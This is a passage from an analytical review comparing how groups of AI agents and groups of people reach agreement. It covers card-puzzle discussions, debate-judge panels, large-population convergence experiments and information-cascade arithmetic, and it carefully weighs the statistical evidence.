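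Shao adopted this comparison after seeing the results. The planned comparison used the 24% figure and gave gaps of 62 and 72 points, but much of those gaps came from silent participants. However, the rule based on submitted answers gives almost the same gaps as the 45 groups, 34.0 and 43.9 points. The excess for these two modes is therefore probably real, although the software required a final answer from every agent but not from every person.

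The gap between AI and human groups may be smaller for other models. Qwen3-14B reached full agreement in 65.7% of the 100 groups. That is far above the human figure of 24%, but only 9 to 14 points above the human figures that exclude inactive participants.

### Agreement on the wrong cards

To check whether the model simply remembered a famous puzzle, Shao replaced the puzzle's letters and numbers with the words maple, birch, lantern and candle, and kept the logic the same. The human row below uses the 24% rule.

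| Groups and task | All agreed on the right cards | All agreed on the same wrong cards |
|---|---|---|
| People, original | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Chat mode, original | 54.0% | 32.0% |
| Reasoning mode, original | 84.0% | 12.0% |
| Chat mode, disguised | 36.7% | 43.3% |
| Reasoning mode, disguised | 24.7% | 74.0% |

Groups of agents in reasoning mode agreed almost every time on both versions, but on the disguised one, 74% of groups agreed on a wrong answer. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that they are right. The result does not show that agents misled each other, because Shao did not test agents on the disguised puzzle without peers, and all of them may have misread an unnatural rule in the same way. No people attempted the disguised puzzle either, so the 74% cannot be compared with a human rate.

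A no-peer control on the original puzzle shows more about what discussion did. Each discussion in this test ran to a fixed length.

| Mode | Messages from peers | All right | All wrong in the same way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Hidden | 26.3% | 4.7% |
| Chat | Visible | 55.0% | 32.0% |
| Reasoning | Hidden | 91.0% | 0% |
| Reasoning | Visible | 88.3% | 11.7% |

In the chat mode, discussion increased agreement on the right answer by 29 points and agreement on a wrong one by 27. In the reasoning mode, every agent in 91% of groups reached the right answer without reading any messages from peers, although only 11% of the participants had started with it. Most of these agents had evidently dropped the answer they were supposed to defend and solved the puzzle.

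Only 33 of the 100 groups had a member who started with the right answer, but with the reasoning mode, an average of 84 groups agreed on the right cards. At least 51 groups therefore went from no right answer to a unanimous right one. The control suggests that the model could have done the same without any discussion, so counting these groups as emergent recoveries would be badly misleading.

Models don't always agree more than people. Shao also replayed the discussions of five Japanese classroom groups on the ethics of using AI in hiring, and the agents' opinions converged less than the students' did. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) found a similar contrast in 1,980 discussions among groups of five agents on topics from citizens' assemblies. The agents began with about a third of the diversity of views found in human assemblies. Discussion then moved their views apart, whereas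 it usually brings people's views closer together. So the excess agreement on the card task can't be a general tendency of models to converge. It may depend on the question having an answer that a model can work out or recall, correctly or not.

### Panels of judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested people and models as judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements about a technology, such as supersonic aircraft, and the judges decided which statement was true. In some conditions the judges then discussed the case among themselves.

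Each panel of models had three or seven judges. The researchers instructed each judge to hold either a true or a false general belief about the topic, such as whether supersonic aircraft exist. Judges with the false belief outnumbered the others by one in half the panels and were outnumbered by one in the rest. Uniform panels consisted of copies of Claude Sonnet 4. Diverse panels used five models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and their judges had different demographic descriptions.

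The next table shows what judges with the less common belief did during the discussion. The counts were calculated from the published percentages and the number of panels.

| Panel | Minority judges of each kind | True belief: gave up the right answer | False belief: adopted the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 3 judges | 198 | 51 (25.8%) | 35 (17.7%) |
| Uniform, 7 judges | 594 | 98 (16.5%) | 51 (8.6%) |
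| Diverse, 3 judges | 198 | 37 (18.7%) | 51 (25.8%) |
| Diverse, 7 judges | 594 | 66 (11.1%) | 165 (27.8%) |

In uniform panels, outnumbered judges gave up right answers more often than they adopted them, and in diverse panels the reverse happened. Carro and colleagues suggest that wrong positions may be more persuasive among identical judges. The evidence for this is weak, because the difference in uniform panels was not significant in their tests after correction for multiple comparisons. The evidence that diverse panels behave differently is strong for panels of seven judges (p < 0.001) but not for panels of three (p = 0.21).

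That difference may arise because diverse panels include models that are readier to drop a false belief, rather than because of diversity of opinion. The judges' beliefs came from their prompts, and some models follow such instructions less firmly than others. With a false belief in its prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 3.5% to 20.2% correct just from reading the opposing arguments, before any discussion. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. Running uniform panels of each of the other four models would test this explanation.

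Carro and colleagues also required some uniform three-judge panels to reach a consensus. Compared with a vote taken just before the discussion, these panels lost 24 right answers and gained 5. But about 16 of the 386 panels never agreed, and the researchers counted those as wrong. So as many as 16 of the 24 losses may be panels that gave no answer, which does less harm than giving a wrong one.

The human judges improved mainly by reading the arguments. Among people who judged alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the 127 who also took part in a discussion, it rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after they had read the arguments, then stood at 62.2% after the discussion. Uniform panels of three models changed just as little at that last stage:

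| Judges | Judgements | Wrong to right during discussion | Right to wrong | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 127 | 6 | 7 | 63.0% → 62.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, uniform panels of 3 | 1,188 | 75 | 81 | 50.5% → 50.0% |

The paper's title therefore refers to people who read a debate, not people who discuss a case with each other. The study doesn't report how often people in the minority switched to the majority's view, so it can't show whether people protect a lone correct judge better than models do. The people also started with their own beliefs, while the models were assigned theirs. Without an assigned belief, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 85% of the time before it read any arguments.

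Voting without discussion worked well for the human judges. When the researchers combined individual judgements into groups of three, the majority was right 43.1% of the time before reading the arguments and 62.5% afterwards. Weighting each vote by the judge's confidence raised the accuracy after reading to 65.3%. This weighting would be risky with these models, because Claude judges with a false belief were more confident when they were wrong than when they were right.

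### A thousand agents with nothing to be right about

Two studies published in journals in August 2026 show much larger populations of agents converging, but neither gave the agents a question with a right answer.

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, the preprint of one of them, gave each agent one of two meaningless options at random. One agent at a time then saw what all the others had chosen and chose again. If m is the lead of the first option, running from −1 to 1, the chance that an agent picks that option is approximately

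$$P(m)=\tfrac12\left[\tanh(\beta m)+1\right]$$

where β, the majority force, measures how strongly a model follows the majority. Suppose 60% of the agents hold the first option, so m is 0.2. With β = 2, an agent picks that option 69% of the time, which is more than its current share, so the lead tends to grow. With β = 0.5, the agent picks it only 55% of the time and the lead shrinks. The dividing line is β = 1.

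For most models, the majority force weakened as the group grew. Groups stopped reaching full agreement in a reasonable time at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B and 80 for GPT-4o. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the force was still strong enough for full agreement at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) attributes the limit to how well a model can detect a narrow lead in a long list of opinions. De Marzo and colleagues had considered a similar explanation but found no major differences between models or list lengths in simple counting tasks.

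The other study, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), rewarded agents for agreeing. Each agent in a pair chose one of two words, and both gained points if the words matched and lost points if they didn't. Individual preferences did not reliably predict which word a population settled on. Single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", for example, but populations of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Larger populations were also more predictable, and above a certain size those that reached agreement always chose the same word.

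Convergence in these experiments is not evidence of error. In the word game, an agent earns points by matching the other agent, so copying a popular word is a good strategy. When the two options are meaningless, an agent has no reason to prefer its own choice. As Öz (2026) notes in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, the 1,000-agent study did not test whether agents can resist a majority that is wrong. To test this, the study would need to give some agents evidence for one option and record how often the population ends on the other.

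### When giving way makes sense

Even when there is a right answer, an agent that joins the majority may be responding sensibly to evidence. Suppose three members are each right 60% of the time on questions with two options, and their errors are independent. One says C and the other two say A. The odds in favour of A are

$$\frac{(0.6/0.4)^2}{0.6/0.4}=1.5$$

so A is right 60% of the time, and the lone member improves its chances by switching. In the split votes that He and colleagues recorded, the lone model was wrong about three times out of four. An agent that knows only that it is outnumbered would usually do well to reconsider.

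The calculation changes if the other two members always make the same mistakes. Their two answers then count as one, the odds are even, and the lone member has no reason to change its answer. Copies of one model are closer to this case than two strangers would be. Kohli's nine judges, from seven model families, were equivalent to only about two independent judges.

Sensible individual choices can also leave a group worse off. In 1992 Abhijit Banerjee, and separately Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, showed how this happens when people decide in turn. Suppose each person has private evidence that points to the right one of two options 70% of the time, and follows it until one option is two choices ahead. From then on, each person should choose the leading option whatever their own evidence says, so the group learns nothing from that evidence.

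Taking the choices in pairs, both are right 49% of the time, both are wrong 9% of the time, and otherwise they cancel out. A long line of people therefore settles on the wrong option with probability

$$\frac{0.09}{0.09+0.49}\approx 15.5\%$$

and adding more people doesn't help. A vote among just 11 people who each used their own evidence would be wrong less than 8% of the time.

*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) describes a related effect in groups that mix people and models. The groups developed shared ways of describing things through "small, locally rational adaptations", but in some conditions they settled on more abstract and less informative descriptions.

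The opposing reading is therefore a fair defence of the agent that gives way, but not of a panel whose aggregator never sees that agent's first answer. It also doesn't fit all the evidence about the agents. A sensible reader would give little weight to text that never addresses the question, yet in tests by Hao and colleagues, such text made GPT-4o more likely to accept a wrong answer. In Shao's chat mode, discussion added nearly as many wrong agreements as right ones. That result is weaker evidence against the opposing reading than it seems, because most agents started from a wrong human answer, and even a careful reader can be misled when most of the evidence is wrong.
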